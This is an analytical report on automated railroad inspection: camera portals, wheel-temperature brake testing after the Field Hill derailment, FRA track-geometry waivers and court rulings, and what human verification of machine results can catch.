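The Association of American Railroads told Luczak that in many cases automated systems outperform human inspectors by detecting critical, visible defects that people often miss. The association gave no comparison to support this. It also acknowledged that developers have not yet trained the systems to assess every type of defect, and that manual inspection still plays an important role. CN uses portal images to spot-check its manual inspections, and Grubbs said "we do quite well". If CN's inspectors seldom miss what the cameras show, the automated systems' advantage on that railroad may be smaller than the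 association suggests. CN could help clarify this by publishing its spot-check results.

### Snow, grease, rare defects and unfamiliar cars

The Canadian researchers examined 124,940 images taken by CPKC's under-car and truck cameras between March and June 2022. Only 0.89 percent were too dark or overexposed for an inspector to use. Another 40 percent had minor faults but remained usable. A person can often work around a faint stripe in an image or switch to another view of the same part. The study did not measure whether software could handle these faults as well as a person can.

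In Saskatchewan, severe snow badly affected inspections of only about 0.48 percent of trains between early 2021 and late 2023. Fences now block some of the drifting snow, and heat pads keep ice off the camera windows. When the pictures are still too poor, the railroad gives the car or train a full manual inspection in the yard. Power loss caused more trouble than snow. In April 2022, a windstorm brought down power lines and put the portal out of service for five weeks. A railroad that relied on portals would therefore still need enough inspectors to cover a long outage.

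Grease on a wheel can look like a crack, particularly in the black-and-white images from CPKC's infrared cameras. Inspectors told Rana that color pictures would help them recognize grease and oil. They also said that the top of the brake shoe is still out of view, and that poor drainage had once clogged a camera under the track.

Rare defects are a particular problem for the software because developers need examples to train it. A cracked axle is extremely dangerous, but so uncommon that a railroad may have very few pictures of one. Researchers have tried to make up for the missing examples with artificial defects. According to Rana, the industry's test center once imitated damage under a car with white plastic containers and a white magnetic sheet a foot square. The software found the white containers, but grey ones were hard to use because they blended in with the underside of the car.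 Finding a large white square is much easier than finding a hairline crack in dirty steel. University of Illinois researchers instead built a virtual car, which let them vary the damage, the lighting and the camera angle.

High scores in research papers often come from narrow tasks. The 2026 survey of deep learning cites a system with 98 percent precision at finding missing rail fasteners in drone images. Nearly all its reports were correct, but precision doesn't measure how many missing fasteners it failed to report. *A Deformable Attention-Based Detection Transformer with Cross-Scale Feature Fusion* (2026) covers a similarly narrow task, inspecting coil springs on locomotives. A railroad would need many such models to cover all the parts of a locomotive or car.

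How well a portal works also depends on the design of the car. The 2008 systems worked only on coal cars, and the researchers planned to add boxcars and covered hoppers next, then flat, intermodal and tank cars. CPKC first used its portal for inspections on potash trains, which travel between the same mines and ports and so give inspectors a fairly uniform set of cars to learn. A general freight train may include tank cars, boxcars and flatcars from dozens of owners. A model that has learned where the ladder is on a coal car may report a good ladder on a tank car as missing, so the railroad would need to test it again, and perhaps retrain it, for each new design.

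## Can wheel-temperature readings stand in for a hands-on brake test?

Unlike camera portals, wheel-temperature detectors can show whether a moving train's brakes work, if they are placed where trains have to brake. In a Canadian comparison on 44 grain trains, the detectors flagged 139 times as many cars as the standing brake test did. But they measure only how well a brake slows its wheels, and a carman walking the train checks much more. Canada now requires the readings, or a longer standing test, for some trains on cold mountain grades. The United States has allowed the readings to replace brake tests only under waivers for particular railroads and routes.

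### Cold wheels and hot wheels

Friction heats a wheel when brake shoes press against it. A heavy train going down a long grade may keep its brakes on for many minutes, so a wheel that is still cold at the bottom probably has a brake that did little or nothing. If the engineer has released the brakes, a very hot wheel suggests a brake that is stuck on.

Either conclusion requires knowing how the train was braking. Locomotives can slow a train with dynamic braking, in which their motors act as generators, and this doesn't heat the cars' wheels. If the engineer relied on it, every wheel could be cold even though every brake worked. On flatter routes, a railroad can have the engineer apply the cars' brakes for the reading. BNSF takes readings near Havre, Montana, during "power braking", when the locomotives keep pulling while the brakes are applied.

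### From a reading to a decision about one car

Transport Canada's *Railway Freight and Passenger Train Brake Inspection and Safety Rules* (2023) set out how a railway must turn the readings into a brake test:

1. The railway matches each reading to a car and sends it to a central computer.
2. The computer checks that the average wheel temperature across the train is high enough to show real braking. If it isn't, the train does not qualify and needs a standing test.
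3. The computer compares each car's wheels with a minimum temperature that the railway has filed with the regulator.
4. A reading taken with the brakes released must show a train average of no more than 100°F and no wheel above 600°F.
5. A car that passes both checks gets a "valid brake status" for up to 30 days. A car that fails triggers an alert, and the railway must mark it for repair and give it an automated single car test, in which a device connected to the car's air system checks its valves and looks for leaks.

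A train can sometimes continue with a failed car. The conductor must check that no more than 5 percent of the cars lack a valid status, that no more than two such cars are in a row, and that none of them is among the last three cars. If the train fails any of these checks, the railway follows its own filed procedure.

The release check is fairly lenient. A dragging brake that heated one wheel to 400°F would pass it, although the railway might have a separate hot-wheel alarm with a lower limit.

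Setting the cold-wheel threshold is harder. Canadian Pacific (CP), now part of CPKC, at first looked for coal cars with wheels below 70°F and three standard deviations (a measure of spread) colder than the train's average. This rule didn't work on grain trains, whose wheel temperatures varied much more.

Suppose a train's wheels average 155°F and one wheel is at 65°F. If the standard deviation is 15°F, that wheel is six standard deviations below average and stands out. If the standard deviation is 40°F, it is only 2.25 below, and the coal rule would miss it. For grain cars, the researchers lowered the required gap to about 1.5 standard deviations, adjusted for each train. They also required a train average of at least 155°F, which matters because a weak brake doesn't stand out in a train full of weak brakes.

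### The Field Hill derailment and the 44 grain trains

On February 4, 2019, a CP grain train ran away down Field Hill in British Columbia and derailed, killing its three crew members. Before it left, the train had passed a No. 1 brake test, Canada's counterpart of the Class I test, which inspectors in Calgary conducted at about −26°C.

According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R19C0015*, the brakes were only about 60 to 62 percent effective as the train descended. An emergency brake application stopped the train, but air kept leaking from the brake cylinders in the cold. After about three hours, braking effort had fallen below 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, and the train rolled away. The board concluded that the No. 1 test can show that a brake responds but not how effective it is.

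The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail Safety Advisory Letter 617-04/20* (2020) describes a 2017 study in which CP, Transport Canada and the National Research Council compared the No. 1 brake test with wheel-temperature detectors on 44 grain trains. The brake test identified five cars with ineffective brakes, and the detectors identified 695. The researchers then sent a random sample of 14 flagged cars for single car tests. All 14 failed and needed repairs.

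Fourteen cars is a small sample, but 14 failures out of 14 would have been unlikely if fewer than about 80 percent of the flagged cars had been defective. Even at 80 percent, the detectors would have found more than 550 bad brakes, while the standing test found five. The letter reports no follow-up tests on cars the detectors passed, so the comparison doesn't show how many bad brakes the detectors missed.

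The ratio of 139 to 1 also comes from an unusually bad fleet. Earlier work had found more cold wheels on grain cars than on coal or potash cars. The detectors flagged nearly 16 cars per train, or about 14 percent of the cars if each train was as long as the 112-car train that derailed. At the time, Canadian rules required at least 95 percent of a train's brakes to be operative when it left an inspection location.

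CP had detectors on its network before the derailment but did not analyze their data for grain cars. Crews had reported poor braking on Field Hill winter after winter, and CP closed the reports without a formal risk assessment. After the derailment, CP monitored every westbound grain train on the route and removed more than 5,000 cars for repair.

### What each method can find

| Condition | Standing brake test | Wheel-temperature readings |
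|---|---|---|
| Brake that applies but grips weakly | Seldom | Yes |
| Brake that leaks off during a long application | Only if the inspector waits long enough | Yes, if it leaks off before the detector |
| Brake that sticks on while the train is moving | Only if it also sticks in the yard | Yes, if the wheel gets hot enough |
| Leak in the brake pipe | Yes | No |
| Piston travel out of range | Yes | Only if the brake becomes weak enough to leave the wheel cold |
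| Worn brake shoe | Yes | Probably not while it still heats the wheel |
| Loose or damaged brake rigging | Yes | Only if it affects braking |
| Bent ladder or cracked coupler | Often, on the same walk | No |

BNSF says its detector program finds "hidden" air leaks. The single car tests that follow an alert can find them, but a wheel-temperature reading cannot locate a leak, and a car with a slow leak may still brake well enough to pass the temperature check.

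The standing test also has the advantage of coming first. A detector at the bottom of a hill finds a weak brake only after the train has relied on that brake to get down. Canada therefore requires a train to have passed a standing test in its direction of travel before it undergoes the temperature test.

People can also detect some of these failures with a better standing test. Canada's "enhanced air brake test" requires a certified inspector to confirm that every car's brakes apply and stay applied for 30 minutes, or 60 if the train will descend a mountain grade longer than five miles. A railway may use this test instead of the detectors. The ordinary No. 1 test does badly partly because it is so short, and an hour's wait would expose many of the leaks it misses.

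### Canada's exemptions and the rule that followed

CP began using detector results in place of the No. 1 test on coal trains in 2011, according to OKthePK's *Automated Train Brake Effectiveness (ATBE) Test Process at Canadian Pacific* (2012). After the safety board's letter, CP said it would expand the method, as reported by Cotey (2020), in *CP says it plans to expand use of improved air-brake testing method*. Transport Canada then approved it in place of No. 1 tests on CP's unit grain trains between western Canada and the Port of Vancouver. (A unit train carries one commodity from one origin to one destination.)

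The 2023 rules go further and require the temperature test, or the enhanced standing test, for unit trains descending mountain grades at −15°C or below. Railways may also use the temperature test in warmer weather and on lesser grades if they file their procedures.

The readings still replace some human work. A car with a valid brake status does not need a new No. 1 test, and neither does a train of such cars that had its temperature test on the previous leg. An empty grain train therefore seems able to return to the prairies without a No. 1 test. Once loaded, it seems to need one before it next goes down the mountain, because a standing test is required before each temperature test.

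### The American waivers

US waivers have let wheel-temperature readings replace mainly mid-trip brake tests. An "extended haul" train may run up to 1,500 miles between brake tests instead of the usual 1,000, and the waivers let some of these trains go farther.

The waivers also excuse the railroads from part of a federal statute that normally lets a car with defective brakes move only to the nearest available place for repair. Some flagged cars can instead continue to a terminal that has the staff and parts. Without this relief, a railroad that searched for cold wheels might have to remove cars all along the route, which would discourage it from searching.

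| Railroad | Trains and route | Test replaced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, from 2017 | Coal trains between Wyoming and White Bluff, Arkansas | Stop at North Platte, Nebraska | Railroad withdrew its renewal request in August 2022 |
| BNSF, from 2019 | Intermodal trains between California and Chicago; later, intermodal and grain trains on the northern route | Stops such as Belen, New Mexico, and Havre, Montana | Railroad requested an extension in August 2024 |
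| CP and Union Pacific, requested 2022 | One pair of potash trains between Saskatchewan and Portland, Oregon | Manual Class I tests | Petition published for comment in March 2022 |

Union Pacific failed to get this permission in 2006, as did the Association of American Railroads in 2013, according to the Brotherhood of Railway Carmen (2018). FRA then approved the Union Pacific pilot in 2017.

In that pilot, 73 percent of the trains skipped the North Platte test after passing a detector at Sheep Creek, Wyoming. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that the detector found nearly three times as many defects as a visual inspection of a standing train, and that its alerts led to 33 percent more bad-order cars overall. Both figures can be right if most bad orders are for problems unrelated to brakes.

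BNSF's program is much larger. The railroad's director of locomotives and air brakes gave the results from 2019 to mid-June 2023 in Price (2023), in *BNSF Petition to FRA Safety Board Expanding BHE Program to Coal Operations*:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Trains run under the waiver | 24,372 |
| Eligible trains that passed | 80.2% |
| Cold-wheel alerts | 21,041 |
| Hot-wheel alerts | 1,704 |
| Automated single car tests | 38,072 |
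| Brake repairs | 41,092 |

Carmen had given these trains a full brake test at their origin, so most of the alerts concern brakes that either passed a standing test or failed soon afterward. That is good evidence that the detectors add something to the standing test. The repair total is weaker evidence, because carmen did far more single car tests than there were alerts, and Price doesn't explain the difference. Price attributes the replacement of about 7,100 main brake valves, out of roughly 18,000 valves of all kinds, to the tests required by the program.

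BNSF's detectors raised slightly less than one alert per train, compared with nearly 16 on CP's grain trains. The cars, weather, hills and thresholds all differed, so the Canadian ratio can't be assumed to hold for an American intermodal train. FreightWaves says BNSF's program found ten times as many brake defects as visual inspection, but also quotes a derailment investigator, Gary Wolf, who puts the increase at "a factor of a hundred". The article gives no method for either figure.

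### The carmen's objections, and their change of mind

Unions objected to the waivers from the start. BLET, the engineers' union, found it ironic to use detectors in place of inspections on coal trains, which are often the heaviest and depend most on their brakes. When Union Pacific sought renewal in 2021, the carmen's president wrote that the railroad had significantly cut its car inspectors in the waiver territory. The Transportation Trades Department added that Union Pacific had provided no evidence for renewal. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 39-page report in which the pilot's oversight committee recommended renewal, though not unanimously. FRA never answered the request, according to FreightWaves, and the railroad withdrew it.

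The carmen objected in most detail to BNSF's plan to add coal trains. Johnson (2021), in *Statement of Richard A. Johnson*, argued that some coal trains would go about 3,000 miles between manual inspections, and that the detectors would not find defects unrelated to brakes and wheels. This is a strong objection because the mid-trip stop is also a chance to notice a broken ladder or coupler. But in a related BNSF waiver, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reasoned that fewer walks along trains should mean fewer injuries to the employees who make them.

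Johnson also accused BNSF of breaking the waiver's conditions. In one case, BNSF added two cars to a train at Havre without an inspection and still recorded the train as having passed. FRA inspectors from five districts looked into the union's complaints, and Johnson reports that four districts substantiated them. They found flagged cars running without repairs, cars with no record of the required single car test, and cars added to trains without a QMI's inspection. The detectors had worked in these cases, and the failures came afterward, in inspecting, repairing or holding the cars. The inspectors also told the oversight committee that they lacked the resources to monitor the waivers BNSF already had.

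In the union's view, a November 2020 change to the conditions made this worse. FRA let BNSF move a flagged car to another repair location if it first passed a conventional Class I or transfer train brake test. A car that had failed under real braking could therefore travel on after passing a standing test, the kind of test that had probably already missed the fault.

By June 2023 the carmen supported the coal expansion. Their new president, Donald Grissom, wrote that the union had helped to tighten the program's controls and had protected its members' work as far as possible, and that the program was producing more repairs and better braking. *FRA administrator stands in the way of brake safety progress* (Stephens, 2024) reports that the program had by then eliminated 11,215 hours of inspection and added 23,144 hours of repair work. Two weeks before Grissom's letter, BNSF had drafted an agreement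 to create two carman positions supporting camera inspection. The union had reasons besides safety to change its mind, but the oversight committee, which included FRA's own specialists and the unions for engineers and conductors, voted unanimously for the expansion.

### Delay at FRA

FRA did not act on the committee's vote. In January 2024, when asked in Congress about the delay, FRA administrator Amit Bose said that technology and visual inspection should work together and that neither should come "at the expense of another". BNSF's program combines them, but it saves time only by dropping some visual inspections.

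Later that year, FRA proposed letting railroads show that a waiver was in the public interest with evidence that it would not eliminate jobs or mandatory visual inspections. BNSF could have shown this more easily for jobs than for inspections.

The waiver's history in 2024 is confusing. FreightWaves reports that FRA tried to end the program in March and then extended it for three years in April. But FreightWaves also describes the program as 17 years old, which doesn't fit a waiver granted in 2019. It may have confused this waiver with BNSF's separate extended-haul waiver, whose docket dates from 2006. FRA's *Petition for Extension of Waiver of Compliance* (2024) shows that BNSF asked on August 1 to extend the wheel-temperature waiver, which would have been odd if FRA had just renewed it. The coal request was still pending that September. Whether FRA has since decided either request is unclear.

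CPKC still wants to expand the system to eastern Canada and the United States, according to Stagl's *Cold wheel technology benefits heat up for CPKC*. CPKC and Union Pacific also petitioned FRA for relief from air brake testing rules in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Railroads Seek Brake Test Waiver for Quicker Trains* (2025), whose summary doesn't mention wheel temperatures. In 2026 the general US brake rules still had no equivalent of Canada's temperature test.

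### Who reviews the readings and signs

In Canada, a professional engineer must approve the algorithms and temperature thresholds before a railway uses them. After that, the computer passes or fails each car. The conductor records the results and checks the limits on failed cars, but the rules do not require a certified car inspector to review the readings of cars that passed. The railway must keep the detector data for 92 days.

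Under BNSF's waiver, a qualified mechanical inspector (QMI) must review the detector data on a train's cars and then inspect the train at its origin, which is similar to what Arouca wants railroads to do with portal images. Later in the trip, the train needs a manual inspection only if fewer than 95 percent of its brake valves pass or the detector's performance is in doubt. A 100-car train with one valve per car could therefore skip that inspection with ineffective brakes on up to five cars.

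An inspection log from Havre, which Johnson attached to the union's objection, shows how BNSF recorded those skipped stops in April 2021. The "Inspected By" column gives a carman's name for most trains, but for at least four trains over two days the entry is "COLD WHEEL DETECTOR", and the date and time of the air test are blank. The comments beside those entries cite the docket number of Union Pacific's waiver instead of BNSF's. The log may not be the legal record of the brake test, but it doesn't list anyone accountable for the decision to let those trains go.

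## What have trials of automated track inspection shown?

American railroads still use camera portals in addition to manual inspections of freight cars, but since 2018 FRA has let some of them inspect track manually less often if they run measuring machines over it more often. The machines find many more faults in the position of the rails than people do, but the trials haven't shown what the skipped manual inspections would have found.

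### What the machines measure

Part 213, the federal rules for track, requires a qualified inspector to look over most busy or fast main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. FRA also sorts track into numbered classes by speed limit, and a railroad may have to run trains at a lower class's speed until it repairs a defect.

A track geometry measurement system does a narrower job than an inspector. Optical and motion sensors on a rail car or locomotive measure the distance between the rails, the difference in their heights, and how straight and level they run. Some systems need no crew and travel in ordinary trains. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) gives their tolerance for the distance between the rails as 0.04 inches. An inspector on foot with good hand tools is likely to measure it only to within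 an eighth of an inch, and an inspector riding in a vehicle can easily see only the larger faults.

The system can't directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, crossties, switches, crossings or joint bars (the plates that bolt rail ends together), according to a Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) letter quoted in the federal appeals court opinion *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2024). Railroads have other machines for some of these, but the FRA's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) concluded that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect in part 213. A CSX inspector quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026) said that dispatchers send the measuring trains down the same tracks every time, so some tracks never get measured.

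### The trials of 2018 to 2022

BNSF ran the first trial, on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming. FRA suspended the visual inspection schedule there, and BNSF increased machine runs and reduced visual inspections in phases, meeting safety targets before each new phase. The D.C. Circuit (2019) denied a petition against FRA's approval of the trial. Five other railroads ran similar trials.

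| Railroad | Length of trial | Last phase reached | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 28 months | 5 of 5 | January 2021 |
| Norfolk Southern | 18 months | 3 of 3 | September 2021 |
| CN | 31 months | 3 of 4 | November 2022 |
| Union Pacific | 29 months | 2 of 2 | November 2022 |
| Canadian Pacific | 27 months | 2 of 2, after dropping a third | November 2022 |
| CSX | 32 months | 2 of 3 | November 2022 |

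The most common reduced schedule was one visual inspection a week. BNSF reduced visual inspections further under its later waiver, to a schedule the court describes as "bi-monthly", which probably means twice a month.

BNSF reported that manual inspections detected 0.01 defects per 100 miles and the machines detected 4.54, according to *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2023), an earlier opinion in the same case. FRA itself found that the machines in the trial detected 200 defects for every one that people detected. FreightWaves reports that BNSF later reduced the rate of geometry defects on its route between Chicago and Los Angeles by 63 percent.

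As of November 2021, no derailment related to track geometry had happened on any test territory. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the whole country had only 382 reportable track-caused derailments in 2020, and a small territory could easily go two years without one. Geometry-related derailments are also the wrong measure of the risk from fewer human inspections, which would be more likely to let a bad crosstie or a cracked joint bar go unnoticed.

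### More machine inspection or less human inspection?

The trials increased machine inspection and reduced visual inspection at the same time, which makes their results hard to interpret. Railroads may run geometry machines as often as they like without a waiver. FRA therefore argued, and the court agreed, that the proper comparison is between full and reduced visual inspection, with frequent machine runs in both cases. The 63 percent improvement doesn't come from that comparison. BNSF probably achieved most of it by finding and repairing more geometry defects, which it could have done without reducing visual inspections.

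Railroads argue that reducing routine patrols itself helps, because inspectors can then concentrate on switches and rail joints. That is plausible, but testing it would require counting defects at switches and joints before and after the change, with the machine schedule held constant.

CSX unintentionally came close to providing a comparison group, because it ran its machines for 32 months without ever cutting visual inspections below twice a week. But its traffic and weather differ from BNSF's, so comparing the two railroads would prove little. Several other railroads also kept to the normal schedule for some or all of their trials, and FRA later warned that such data cannot show that cutting visual inspections is safe. When FRA analyzed all the trials in October 2023, it concluded only that the machines had potential safety benefits.

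### FRA's refusals and the court's order

In January 2021 FRA gave BNSF a waiver for the trial territory and the Chicago to Los Angeles route, which added 4,635 miles of track. BNSF had asked to include its whole network. FRA thought that weather, geography and operations varied too much across the network, but it set conditions for expanding the waiver later. That June BNSF asked to add its Chicago to Seattle route and a line in Wyoming. FRA refused in March 2022, saying that an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others was still studying the subject.

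BNSF challenged the refusal in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court threw it out in March 2023 because FRA had "barely articulated any basis" for it. FRA refused again in June, with a longer explanation. A year later the court rejected all three of FRA's reasons and ordered it to expand the waiver:

- FRA wanted to wait for the advisory committee, but the committee had since disbanded its work on track inspection without agreement. FRA had also granted the 2021 waiver while the committee was already studying the question.
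- FRA said BNSF had not shown that expansion would improve safety. The statute requires only that a waiver be consistent with safety. FRA also failed to explain why defects the machines can't find mattered more than they had in 2021.
- FRA said BNSF's record under the waiver did not justify expansion. The court held that FRA had promised to expand the waiver if BNSF met certain conditions, and FRA did not seem to dispute that BNSF had met them.

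Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but dissented from the order. He thought meeting the conditions entitled BNSF to ask for an expansion but did not guarantee one.

Railroads can fairly quote the court's statement that BNSF's program "appears to have been an unqualified success". But the judges had no evidence separating the effect of fewer visual inspections from that of more machine runs. They did not need it, because they based their ruling on FRA's explanations and its earlier promise.

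The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) took a different approach in *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a rule it proposed that October. The rule would keep the visual inspections and require at least three machine runs a year on most of the important track. Railroads would have to act on a defect within an hour of the machine passing over it, and a qualified employee would have to interpret and sign each report. This is close to what supporters of human sign-off want for rail cars. The railroads already ran their machines often enough to comply, so most of the estimated cost came from the one-hour deadline, for which FRA expected them to hire 94 workers. The Association of American Railroads called the proposal a missed opportunity, while the track workers' union applauded it, according to Trains' *FRA proposes automated track inspection regulations* (2024).

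### The waiver of December 2025

In April 2025 the association asked FRA to let all its members cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month, with monthly automated inspections. Unions and a dozen senators objected. A letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) cited the NTSB's warning against replacing inspectors, from its investigation of a 2021 Amtrak derailment at Joplin, Montana. The train derailed on BNSF track that BNSF's waiver at the time did not cover.

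FRA granted part of the request on December 5, for five years, and opened the waiver to other railroads. Federal Railroad Administration (2025) lists the conditions, including these:

- Visual inspections may drop to one a week. A machine must cover all the main track and sidings in the waiver territory at least once a month.
- A trained person must review the machine's data. Every alert counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it erroneous, and the railroad must verify each defect on the ground.
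- The railroad must protect trains from a severe defect as soon as the reviewer validates it, and from any other within 24 hours. (A severe defect is one that requires lowering the speed limit by two or more track classes.)
- The machines may find no more than 2 defects, and no more than 0.1 severe defects, per 100 miles tested. A group of lines that exceeds either limit must return to the normal visual schedule the next week, until it meets both again.
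- The railroad must report monthly on inspections, derailments and the defects found by each method, and FRA publishes the reports.

FRA's conditions also prohibit a railroad from lowering the speed limit just before a machine run and raising it afterward without repairing anything. The lower limit would hold the track to a looser standard during the run.

Objectors had worried most about the schedule of visual inspections and the time allowed for repairs. In response, FRA allowed a smaller cut in visual inspections than the railroads wanted and rejected their proposed repair deadlines of 48 hours for severe defects and 72 hours for others. It may consider further cuts after the first year.

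If a railroad already ran its machines monthly, the waiver mainly changes human inspection, so FRA could learn more about the effect of reducing it by comparing the track before and after than it could from the trials. The waiver's automatic limits are less useful because they count only geometry defects found by machines. If bad crossties accumulated because people inspected the track only weekly, the limits would not restore the second inspection. FRA could still pause the waiver, but it would first have to notice the problem some other way.

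### Results from 2026 and the union's objections

Union Pacific began using the waiver on March 29, 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern lines on April 5, according to the track workers' union, BMWED. BNSF planned to add its northern lines in July, and CSX notified FRA that it would start on July 1. BMWED estimated that the waiver would cover nearly 33 percent of Class I railroads' track miles by July.

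CSX's part of the waiver covers about 4,516 miles of track, including most of its Interstate 95 corridor, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). CSX never went below two visual inspections a week in its own trial, so it had no results to show that one a week would be enough. It also declined to collect the optional data that FRA wanted on whether the waiver leads to earlier repairs, fewer injuries to inspectors or more efficient operations, the benefits the railroads' association had claimed.

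The union compiled these counts from the railroads' filings:

| Railroad and period | All defects found by people | Geometry defects found by people | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, April 2026, before the waiver | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| BNSF's southern lines, first month | 2,560 | Not given | 157 |
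| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | Not given | 90 |

BMWED cites these figures to show that people find far more defects than machines do, while the railroads' association says automated inspection finds 200 times more than people do. The two claims count different kinds of defects. About 98 percent of the defects that BNSF's inspectors found were not geometry defects. Among geometry defects alone, the machines found more than four times as many as the inspectors. The 200-to-1 figure almost certainly covers only geometry defects too, because CSX's inspectors recorded 0.44 defects of all kinds per 100 miles, 44 times the rate BNSF had reported for manual inspection.

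BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects, while its machines found 10. The inspectors went out more often, so they had more chances to find defects, but the result also fits FRA's observation that people easily see large deviations. The machines' main advantage is finding small deviations early.

At CSX, inspectors sent to verify defects flagged by the machines could not find 33 percent of them. Some were probably false alarms. Others may have been real, because the machine measures near a loaded wheel, and rails that spread under a train's weight can look fine when an inspector measures them with no train on the track.

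BMWED also says that machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects. Nothing in the table suggests that this figure is too low, since geometry defects made up only about 8 to 19 percent of all defects recorded before the waiver, depending on the railroad. But these percentages don't measure danger, because none of the counts shows which defects would have caused a derailment.

The union also complains that Union Pacific and BNSF supplied summaries instead of the full measurements, that many machine runs were short and fragmented, and that a good average across a large reporting group can hide a bad line. FRA's conditions require "inspection records", which may not mean every raw measurement. The complaint about averages is stronger, particularly at CSX, which put all 40 of its subdivisions into one group. This grouping is also risky for CSX, because if the group fails, all 40 must go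 back to two visual inspections a week.

Accident data will take longer. A Norfolk Southern line near Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on August 2 and had four derailments in 2026, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The railroad said its local track inspection was not automated, so the derailments can't simply be blamed on the waiver.

### The Secure Tracks Act

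Senators Tammy Baldwin (D-Wisconsin) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced the Secure Tracks Act on March 4, 2026. Representative Dina Titus led the House version. The bills are S. 3987 and H.R. 7784, according to Safety+Health's *Bipartisan railroad safety bill would keep people involved in track inspections*.

The act would require two visual inspections a week on all main line track of Class 3 or higher, as well as machine runs at set intervals. This would end the waiver's main provision, which lets railroads do fewer visual inspections if they also inspect track by machine. It would also require more than the regular schedule, under which lightly used Class 3 track without passenger trains needs only one inspection a week. Railroads would have to act on any defect immediately, and only the qualified inspector who found it could authorize train movements for repairs on track that is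 out of service. The act would bar waivers in the same way as the amendment that Titus later added to the House transportation bill.

The act would require fewer machine runs than the waiver does. The matching text that the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee posted requires four runs a year on busy Class 4 track and on Class 5 track, while the waiver requires 12. A railroad that lost the waiver could therefore run its machines less often, although many railroads have used them voluntarily for years. BMWED supports the act but also wants more machine runs than the current rules require.

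The railroads' association replied that the rate of track-caused accidents in 2025 was the lowest in history, partly because of automated inspection (Trains, *New legislation would require railroads to conduct automated and human track inspections*, 2026). That is a good argument for automated inspection but not against the act, because most railroads were still doing the two visual inspections a week in 2025 that the act would require.

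### What carries over to rail cars

The division of labor between machines and inspectors on track also applies well to rail cars. A track geometry machine measures a few things more precisely than any inspector, as a wheel-temperature detector does for brakes, but people find a much wider range of defects. A railroad that wanted to reduce car inspections could copy much of the 2025 waiver, including the trained reviewer, the checks on the ground, the published monthly counts and the automatic return to full inspection. It would need to set limits for the defects its machines can't detect.

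The trial results themselves apply much less to locomotives and rail cars. Geometry machines compare a distance with a legal limit, whereas portal software has to classify a dark line in a picture as a crack or grease. FRA also runs its own geometry cars and can compare their measurements with a railroad's. Checking a portal in the same way would take a second set of cameras or a very careful inspection by hand.

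Track also stays in place, so if an inspector misses a loose joint bar on Monday, another inspection of the same joint follows within days, even under the waiver. A freight car with a missed defect may by then be 1,000 miles away on another railroad, with no portal on its route. Because the rules tie car inspections to departures instead of a weekly schedule, dropping every second inspection would send some trains out uninspected.

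Track inspectors must sign a record of each scheduled inspection, so FRA can count what they found before and after a change. Section 215.13 requires no such record for freight cars, so a railroad would have to start recording what its carmen find before it began a similar trial on its cars.

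## What counts as verification, and does a human check catch the machine's misses?

The lapsed Rail Worker and Community Safety Act was much vaguer about the human check than FRA's 2025 track waiver. At least five tasks could fit the Act's phrase "verification or validation" by a qualified mechanical inspector (QMI), and only some of them can catch what the machine missed.

### Five kinds of check

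| Check | Errors it can correct | Errors it leaves | Would it count as "verification or validation"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming alerts on a screen | False alarms that are obvious in the picture | All misses, and false alarms that look real | Probably |
| Reviewing all the images | False alarms, and misses that a camera photographed | Defects that no picture shows | Yes |
| Confirming alerts at the car | Most false alarms, and wrong estimates of severity | Misses, unless the inspector happens to notice one | Probably |
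| Full independent inspection | False alarms and misses, including some defects that cameras can't show | Defects hidden from people too, such as a crack inside a wheel | Yes |
| Auditing a sample of trains | Faults in the system, such as a badly set threshold | Errors on every train outside the sample | Only if FRA defined validation that way |

If a QMI checks only the alerts, a train with no alerts leaves nothing to check. The bill covered "any inspection" that used the technology, so a QMI would have had to verify the finding that nothing was wrong, and the only way to do that is to look at the cars or their pictures. But a railroad could have argued that a QMI who read and signed an empty list had verified the result, and the bill's text didn't clearly rule out that reading.

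Reviewing all the images avoids this problem but can take many hours. At one second per picture, a reviewer would need almost 42 hours for a 150-car train at Norfolk Southern, which takes about 1,000 pictures per car, and three hours at CPKC, which takes 72. Image review can also help developers build better detection software. MxV Rail (2023) describes a web viewer that stores an inspector's markings and comments in a database for developers to use.

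Sending an inspector to the car is usually the best way to settle a doubtful alert, because the inspector can touch the part and wipe off the grease, but it isn't foolproof. Human-factors researchers at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center studied the same task on track in *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (France, Melnik and colleagues, 2021). They suggest that an inspector who finds nothing check again later, because some track defects appear only under a train's weight. A brake that sticks only while the train is moving would cause the same difficulty in a yard.

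In a full independent inspection, the inspector examines the car and reaches a conclusion before seeing the machine's. American railroads now do something close to this, but often in the opposite order, with the machine checking the person. Fleps of Norfolk Southern told WYSU (2023) that the railroad's cameras are meant to pick up anything the inspection crew missed. This order can catch as many defects as a person checking the machine, provided that both examine the whole car and somebody acts on what either finds.

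### Checking one result and validating a system

A QMI checks a result by determining whether a particular coupler is cracked, but a railroad can validate the system only by measuring how often it detects cracked couplers across more than one car.

When a qualified mechanical inspector (QMI) confirms the machine's alerts, the railroad learns how often the alerts are right, but not how many defects the machine missed. If 900 of 1,000 alerts prove correct, the machine may have found 900 of 950 defects or 900 of 3,000. To find out, somebody has to inspect cars that the machine passed.

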